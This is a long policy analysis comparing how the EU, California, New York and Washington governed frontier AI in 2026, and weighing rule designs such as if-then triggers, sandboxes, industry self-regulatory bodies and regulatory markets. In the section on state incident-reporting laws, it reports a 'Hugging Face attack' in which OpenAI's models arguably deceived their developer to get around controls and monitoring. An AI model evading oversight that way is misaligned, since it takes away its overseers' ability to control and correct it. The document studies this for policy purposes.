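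Bastians and Herbosch write that OpenAI informed the AI Office as well as publishing an account. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, still complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports, citing a Commission spokesperson, that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later security incident, known as RubyGems. The office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act requires "serious incidents" to be reported without undue delay, but Euractiv points out that it isn't entirely clear how serious an incident has to be.

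So far, this part of the Act has adapted to surprise. The office could question companies about an event the drafters hadn't foreseen without needing a new law. But requesting information is an easy test, and ordering a company to change how it runs its internal experiments would be a harder one, because the company could challenge the order in court. The Commission also has to consider how the US government might react. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

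### California and New York

American states have taken a lighter approach that starts from companies' own safety frameworks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also requires reports of some incidents and protects employees who warn officials. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but doesn't take effect until January 2027.

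| | EU AI Act, most capable models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Models above 10²⁶ operations, from developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
| Main duty | Evaluate models and reduce serious risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
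| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 makes a company's promises legally enforceable without setting their content. If a company breaks a rule it has published, the state's attorney general can sue. The law doesn't specify which tests a company must run or how much risk is too much, so it needs no amendment when the best tests change. But it may be too flexible, because a company can also change its promises, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training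 unilaterally, and it did not prevent the withdrawal. The law may even encourage companies to make vaguer promises, since precise ones are easier to break.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. In August 2026, Anthropic was bringing in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue at that rate would be almost $2 billion. A lawsuit could still hurt a company's reputation and would force the company to explain itself in court.

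The first public dispute came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as high-risk for cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that the framework required at that level to protect against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it didn't think this model had shown. The attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating.

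Before SB 53, OpenAI could have settled the argument by explaining what it had meant. Under the law, a judge can settle it, but only if the attorney general brings a case. The dispute shows that a sentence written as company policy may be too vague to serve as a legal duty, though it doesn't show whether OpenAI broke the law.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a bigger gap. In Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, two lawyers examined whether SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, would require OpenAI to report it. All three define a reportable incident in the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth requires all of the following:

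1. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
2. It does so outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour.
3. The incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena think that OpenAI's models arguably met the first two conditions, though it is hard to say whether the models deceived anyone or simply used every available means to finish the task. They consider the third condition the hardest to satisfy, because the attack did little financial damage. They conclude that OpenAI might not have had to report what was then the industry's best-known failure of control. Even if it did have to, the laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Their best objection is that the duty to report depends on facts that officials often can't establish without the information a report would contain, such as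 whether a model deceived its developer or whether an incident points to a catastrophe.

The reporting rules therefore hardly mattered when something unforeseen happened. The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. A less open company could have kept a similar incident quiet without clearly breaking the law.

The state laws may also miss dangerous models from smaller developers. When Newsom vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he objected that it focused on the most expensive models while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same gap. An early version would have had the attorney general report to the legislature if small developers became dangerous, but legislators dropped the idea. CSIS found that legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to SB 53 in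 July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, and that the RAISE Act lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its requirement for outside evaluators. CSIS concludes that, in general, the bills that passed were those that stayed close to what companies already did.

### Washington without a standing rule

The United States has no federal law for frontier models, and the Trump administration has tried to stop the states from writing their own. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined ways to withhold some federal money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal state laws, though, and states continued to pass them.

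Anthropic's Claude Mythos then surprised the administration. The model, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026, could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order under which future models with serious security implications would reach the public "after they've been proven safe". Taken literally, this is the strong precautionary principle, even though the administration had opposed regulation. On 21 May Trump cancelled the signing of a draft order. PBS quotes him as saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

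The order he signed on 2 June asked officials to design a voluntary framework by 1 August under which developers could show new models to the government before release (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). The government would have up to 30 days with a model, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to qualify, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licences or approvals (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

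Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to Mythos or Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The company said it had received no specific details of the security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Digital Policy Alert records that the department later authorised release to selected partners and ended the directive on 30 June.

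The June order played no part in the first serious case after it. It described how developers could cooperate but not what the government would do if it was alarmed, and officials used export law instead. That law is a standing rule with real penalties, but officials had never applied it to model access in this way, so Anthropic could hardly have known which of the model's abilities would trigger it or how to satisfy the department.

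In August the administration agreed on the voluntary framework with leading companies and then declined to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, learned some of its contents from people who knew about the talks. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined either condition. The framework appears to leave out models that anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that most worry officials in Washington.

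People with opposing views on regulation criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook can't protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. Thierer, the advocate of permissionless innovation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. Smaller companies feared that customers would prefer models with the government's apparent approval. A bill to make reviews mandatory failed in the Senate on 29 September, the day of the White House accord, so the framework remained voluntary.

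These events support the view that a government without AI rules will still intervene when it is frightened enough, and they suggest that its interventions are harder to predict. Developers in the EU can look up the threshold, the duties and the maximum fine, but a US developer in June 2026 could read an order that ruled out licences and learn ten days later that a rival needed one.

Improvised action does have advantages, since it can be quick and temporary. The Commerce Department acted within weeks of the government growing alarmed and lifted its restriction after 18 days, whereas the AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. The option-value argument would also support such a restriction if the danger were real and the government used the time to learn about it. Without a public explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the government used the time that way.

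Standing rules don't guarantee predictability either. European companies learned only weeks before the deadline for the high-risk rules that they definitely wouldn't have to meet it, and those that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than necessary. The EU also turned to a different law when Grok surprised it, much as the Commerce Department did with Mythos. A government that passes an AI law keeps its older powers over trade, crime and national security, and may still use them in an emergency. But with a published rule, a company can find out beforehand what officials will ask for, and it has a text to cite in court if they ask for more.

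## Can rules be binding and still adapt?

Developers know what to expect from a published rule, but the rule goes out of date. Legislators can let someone update it without a new law, but they must then decide whom to trust with that power. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that an "adaptive" institution is also a discretionary one. If a body can revise its standards at any time, it is always open to lobbying by the companies that understand the technology best.

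The table compares five designs that try to keep rules both binding and current.

| Design | Who writes the rule | What changes it | Who checks compliance | Who can stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review or expiry date | The legislature | A date | Whichever agency enforces the law | Nobody, unless the law gives an agency that power |
| If-then rule, a duty that begins when a model shows a listed ability | The legislature or an agency | A test result | The developer, outside testers or an agency | The agency, if the duty includes a halt |
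| Regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial | The regulator, for each trial | What the trial reveals | The regulator | The regulator, during the trial |
| Supervised self-regulatory body | The industry, with a government agency's approval | A decision by the body or the agency | The body's examiners | The body or the agency |
| Regulatory market | The government sets targets, and licensed private regulators write the detailed rules | New targets or better methods | The private regulators, whom the government checks | The private regulator, by refusing approval |

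### Rules with a date on them

Legislators can require officials to review a rule by a certain date, or make the rule expire unless the legislature votes to renew it. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic proposes that an agency review at least once a year which developers the law covers. Required reviews would address Thierer's complaint that rules are neglected. Most of the federal regulations in the survey he cited had never changed.

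If officials miss a scheduled review, the old rule stays in force, though it may cover the wrong models, whereas a rule with an expiry date lapses unless they renew it. In September 2025, a US law that protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed during a budget dispute, although it had broad support in both parties. Congress revived it about six weeks later. A law requiring tests of AI models could lapse in the same way, for reasons unrelated to AI.

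An expiry date suits an emergency measure, such as the Commerce Department's June restriction on Anthropic's models, because officials who want to keep the measure have to explain why. For a modest duty to test models, an outdated rule probably does less harm than no rule, so it is safer to review the duty without having it expire. Even a yearly review can come eleven months after an unexpected development makes it necessary.

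### If-then rules

An if-then rule is triggered by a measurement instead of a date. The companies' safety frameworks already contain voluntary rules of this kind, such as Anthropic's threshold for help with weapons. Thomas (2026) describes a binding version in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. A model that scores above a set level on a biological risk test would have to undergo further tests, and its developer would have to fix any problem or hold the model back.

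If the ability never appears, the rule requires little of developers beyond running the tests. But lawmakers need a test that works. According to Khan, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help. Even the tests for whether AI systems can help with weapons are unsettled. Agreeing on definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents count.

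A fast-moving developer may also pass the trigger between tests. If the length of tasks models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will roughly triple in six months. A rule that relied on testing twice a year would therefore need a trigger at about a third of the level that worries lawmakers, which would cause more false alarms.

Khan thinks the design of the tests could matter more than the wording of the law. If companies write the benchmarks under a neutral statute, they effectively decide what counts as dangerous.

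### Sandboxes

Some dangers appear only once people use a system. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries its product on real customers for a fixed period, under conditions the regulator sets and can tighten. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known sandbox in 2016 for new financial products.

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) studied the sandbox's effects in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*. Companies that entered raised 15% more capital than comparable companies that hadn't, and their probability of raising capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive. So the sandbox seems to have helped young companies attract investors, perhaps partly because investors treated admission as a mark of quality. The study doesn't show that customers were safer, and safety is the main reason to want a sandbox for AI.

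The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. Authorities can't fine a company under the Act if it follows their guidance in good faith, though it still has to pay for any damage it causes to others. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but many governments weren't ready, and the Digital Omnibus gave them more time. Spain started early and chose twelve high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025. It is too soon to tell whether regulators learn much from these trials.

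A sandbox suits a program with one job, such as deciding which emergency patients a doctor should see first, because a few hundred cases can reveal a lot about it. Kaivanto's doubts about sandboxes for general-purpose models seem justified, since a thousand people in a trial will try only a fraction of what a hundred million users will. A voluntary sandbox also does nothing about companies that stay out. The required trials that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend would cover those companies, at least for releases they can reverse.

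### Industry bodies with a supervisor

FINRA, the brokers' organisation that inspired SAFA, answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas writes that more than 3,000 firms belong to it and that their fees pay for a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's own. The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. A firm can appeal against FINRA's penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court.

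FINRA can change its rules at two speeds. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major revision first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. In Thomas's version for AI, updating a benchmark would follow the fast process, and adding a new duty would follow the slow one. Companies would lend the self-regulatory body technical staff and each hold a seat on its board, alongside independent directors. The government agency would have the final say over rules and penalties.

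The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for electricity companies to keep the power grid stable. Compliance was still voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people. Two years later Congress provided for compulsory standards, supervised by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. A violation can now cost a company more than $1 million a day.

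Legal force didn't make NERC quick to adapt. Industry members vote on its standards. The commission can reject a standard or order NERC to write one, but can't write one itself. After cold weather shut down power stations in Texas in 2011, NERC issued voluntary advice on preparing for winter. Ten years later a worse freeze left millions of Texans without power, and more than 200 people died. Binding cold-weather standards followed. Given the clear warning in 2011, a likely reason for the delay is that companies that would have had to pay for the precautions also had a vote on them.

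The brokers' body has had conflicts of interest too. In 1994 two economists found that dealers on the Nasdaq market hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at customers' expense. The dealers strongly influenced the organisation that policed them, a predecessor of FINRA. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on the organisation's board.

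Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) names FINRA and NERC as models for a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. AI companies would fund it, and a federal agency would supervise it and could veto its rules. Every company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Google suggests 10²⁶ operations as a temporary threshold, until experts can replace it with a test of whether a model gives meaningful help with cyberattacks or weapons.

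FARO would start by checking procedures. Each company would publish its own safety framework, and a professional audit firm would check annually whether the company had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, the company would attest to FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate testing standards. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, and companies could respond to the findings before the report became final. Only FARO would receive the report. Audits of the models' actual safety would come later, once FARO had adequate standards.

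It makes sense to check procedures while the standards are still missing, but FARO could get stuck at that stage, as Responsible Care's certifiers did. The comparison isn't exact, because FARO would have a government agency behind it, but the agency would need to insist on moving to the later stage.

### Regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an arrangement with several private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to regulate AI in detail, and that competition could attract both. With an invented target, it would work roughly like this:

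1. The government sets an outcome, for instance that expert testers must fail in at least 999 of 1,000 attempts to get a model's help with a biological weapon.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve this outcome.
3. Every developer has to choose one of them and pay for its services.
4. The private regulators compete to achieve the outcome at lower cost and with less delay.
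5. The government checks their results and withdraws the licence of any that falls short.

The last step is the hardest for rare disasters. Suppose developers under a lax regulator have a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, while those under a strict one have a 0.2% chance. After ten years, the lax regulator still has an 82% chance of having seen no disaster. Meanwhile, it can offer cheaper and faster approvals and win more customers. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could switch to an agency that gave higher ratings.

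The government could test models itself instead of waiting for disasters. Thomas objects that this would duplicate the private regulators' work. His objection is strongest for catastrophic risks. But a government can count medical chatbots' errors fairly easily, so competition among private regulators could work well in that area.

Under Anthropic's framework, a government agency would rate outside evaluators and could assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. This would prevent "evaluator shopping", the framework's term for developers choosing the most lenient evaluator. Random assignment would also remove much of the competition for customers that Hadfield and Clark rely on, though evaluators would still compete for good ratings.

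Another version, called private governance, protects companies from some lawsuits if they join a certified private body. All members lose that protection if the body loses its certificate because of one member's failure. AI companies would then share some of the consequences of each other's failures, as nuclear utilities do. Thomas doubts that this would create strong pressure in a specialised body with few members. A California bill, SB 813, would also offer liability benefits to companies that pass private verification, but reckless companies could decline to take part.

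### What the companies asked for in 2026

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five large developers. It finds that their most consequential disagreement is over whether to slow or stop frontier development. The table covers four of the companies and includes what Anthropic and OpenAI added on 30 November.

| | Check before release | Power to stop a model | Limit on the pace of progress |
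| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Compulsory tests by a government agency or licensed testers | The government can block releases, and also training and use inside the company | A waiting period before new models help build better ones, and a limit on the industry's rate of progress |
| OpenAI | Compulsory evaluation by a federal centre, with a deadline | The centre can only recommend changes | Shared limits on capability that loosen as safety improves, with no number or enforcer |
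| Google | The company attests to FARO that it followed its own framework | No discretionary government power to block a release | None proposed |
| Meta | None, but the government would receive partly trained models and technical staff during training | None proposed | None proposed |

Anthropic would give the government the most power. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles: risk assessments, compulsory testing, evaluators inside every frontier company, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Anthropic's June framework focused on blocking deployment, but the November outline would also let the government block training. This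 matters because the summer's attacks began inside laboratories.

Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for such decisions, to prevent arbitrary and secret ones. In June, his company had received an order with little explanation. The administration also asked OpenAI that month to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme.

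The speed limit could be a waiting period during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Inspectors could check this from computer logs without measuring progress precisely, although they would need to agree on what "much more capable" means. If a company finished a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait, like the one Anthropic has adopted, would remove about 15% of the time it could use each model for that research. A limit on the whole industry's rate of progress would be much harder to enforce, because METR's estimates varied widely even for a single company.

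In his June essay, Amodei explains that Anthropic first supported transparency laws, rather than binding rules this strict, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability showed that it was time for stronger rules. This resembles an if-then rule, except that Anthropic decided for itself when the condition was met. Amodei adds that governments may need harsher measures if models come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, but he gives no test for when that happens.

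OpenAI's June blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that already tests some models. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan warns that this check would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. The blueprint would also replace the states' frontier safety laws with a federal one. Khan adds that if Congress did this before CAISI had working tests, it would remove the old rules before the new ones could function.

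In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company should have to show its safeguards are good enough before it passes each threshold.

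The proposed measure is *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested it a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. If a model gives the correct next pieces of text the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>)/*N*).

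A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If the probability rises to one in four, perplexity falls to 4, so lower is better. Perplexity can keep improving after a model has learned to answer every exam question, when its exam score can no longer rise. But companies divide text into pieces differently and would have to agree on a common unit. They would also need to keep the test text secret, because a model's perplexity would be misleadingly low on text it had already seen.

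The larger problem is that a model can become more dangerous without getting better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures. For example, a company can give it better tools or train it by trial and error to hack. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is closer to the real concern, but perplexity doesn't measure it. The proposal doesn't bind anyone yet, and Constantin notes that OpenAI didn't say where the first threshold should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

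Meta disagrees with the others about where safety comes from. Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and distrusts plans that restrict advanced AI to a few institutions. Pielemeier and colleagues report that he rejects review before release, warning that even a month's delay could lose the United States its lead. Sharing partly trained models could let officials see a danger earlier than Google's attestation would, but Meta offers them no power to act on it. Zuckerberg's essay doesn't mention outside audits, though he later signed the White House accord that calls for them. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June, Meta was the only major US developer that wasn't submitting models for federal review.

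According to ARI, none of the earlier laws and proposals required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. Amodei's November outline comes closer because it would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Its chances of becoming law are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a Columbia University professor whom Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto regulation.

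### A danger the tests missed

Suppose a model passes every required test and reaches ten million users. Two months later, a security researcher finds that the model can take control of a water utility's pumps if it has access to a common engineering program. Nobody had tested for this, and it has caused no harm.

Under FARO, the company's attestation is still true because it followed its framework, which didn't mention pumps. FARO could add a test, which might apply within days under a fast procedure like FINRA's, but it would mainly help with the next model. Google's proposal doesn't give FARO an explicit power to withdraw a model already in use. The next audit could be ten months away, and the public wouldn't see the report. The company would probably fix the problem to protect its reputation. If it refused, Thomas's version would work better, because the industry body could suspend the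 model, and the government agency could go to court if the body failed to act.

Anthropic's June framework includes a power to restrict models already in use, but officials might not be able to use it quickly. A company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the definition of an incident has much the same weakness that Arnold and Llerena found in the state laws. It covers theft of the model or malicious changes to it, actual harm, and deception of the developer, and the pump ability is none of these. Unless the company discloses the ability sooner, officials might first learn of it from the company's next risk report, up to six months later. An independent evaluator would then review the report. If the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, the agency could seek restrictions.

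How fast that happened would depend on which of the framework's optional protections against overreach Congress had chosen. One would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Another would require it to sue, although it could get a temporary order if a catastrophe was imminent. These protections would have made the June restriction on Anthropic more predictable, but they would slow the response to the pumps.

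Two changes would help under either design. The law could require companies to report a newly discovered dangerous ability within days, even if it had harmed no one. The agency could then order an immediate retest and, if the retest confirmed the danger, impose a restriction that lapsed after a few weeks unless a court extended it. Annoying ten million users for a few weeks with a mistaken restriction would be less harmful than missing a danger that could cut off a city's water.

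### Who would do the testing?

A rule that requires tests before release depends on how many models the testers can evaluate. Suppose companies submit 20 models a year and the agency can evaluate 12. Under OpenAI's deadline rule, eight models a year reach the public without a full evaluation. If models have to wait instead, the backlog grows by eight each year, and safe models are delayed along with dangerous ones. Khan suggests extending the deadline for a limited time. That helps with a temporary rush, but a permanent shortage of testers requires hiring more of them or writing a rule that covers fewer models.

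A draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks the main difficulty is hiring experts, who are expensive and can earn more at AI companies. Computing power is less of a problem, because testing a model takes much less of it than training one. Thomas expects an industry-funded body to solve the hiring problem by paying market salaries. A public agency could also charge fees. American drug companies have helped pay for the FDA's reviews since 1992, and the reviews became faster.

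Anthropic wants developers to hire independent evaluators within six months of a law's passage, but admits that the field of independent evaluators isn't mature yet. ARI therefore wants the government to do the testing first and hand over some of it later. Khan also favours considering government testers, because there are only about five frontier developers to examine. Government testing seems the better starting point, though the number of models and versions could grow until the government needs private help.

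Government testers would still come largely from the companies, and many would expect to return. Khan recommends waiting periods between company and government jobs, and keeping people off cases that involve a former employer.

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is more serious for a body whose members help write its rules. Gondwe (2026) objects in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that companies would fund FARO, supply most of its knowledge and sit on its board. Google also wants the board to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race", which Gondwe fears would make caution look unpatriotic. He recommends a public-interest majority on the board, funding required by law, public summaries of audits and limits on people moving between FARO and the companies.

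Thomas replies that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that formal rulemaking would at least happen in public. He is less worried about rules that keep out small competitors, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build. Openness isn't enough, though, since NERC's members delayed winter standards through a formal process. The government agency should be able to write a rule itself when the industry won't. The SEC has that power over FINRA's rules, and Congress could give an AI regulator the same power.

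### Downloaded and foreign models

None of these designs works well once people can download a model, since nobody can recall the copies. Khan points out that a duty to report incidents largely fails too, because the developer can't see what people do with the model. Meta released a new model for developers in August 2026 and emphasised open access, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026).

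The best answer is to treat publishing a model's weights as a separate decision. A company could offer the model on its own servers for several months before letting anyone download it. That would have given the researcher time to find the problem with the pumps while the company could still fix it. The delay would have to apply only to models with seriously dangerous abilities, or it would burden thousands of harmless ones. A delay won't reveal every problem, so Anthropic's framework also recommends strengthening defences against biological and cyber attacks, and warns that stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build.

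A country's rules have limited reach over foreign developers. A government can require tests before a foreign company sells access to a model in that government's market, as the EU does, but it can't inspect a laboratory in another country. Google hopes other governments will sign agreements with the United States to accept FARO's verification. This would spare companies repeated tests, but Gondwe worries that countries with little say in FARO's standards would end up relying on verification that misses some problems, such as failures in local languages.

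Amodei responds to fears about China by proposing to restrict its access to chips and data centres and to protect American models from theft, which should leave time for safety rules at home. This depends on how well the restrictions work, and Chinese developers would still operate under different rules. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for national and international standards that fit together, with common measurements and ways of reporting incidents. A small step in that direction is a White House move to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote to his November essay. The hotline could help the two governments warn each other even if they never agree on a limit.
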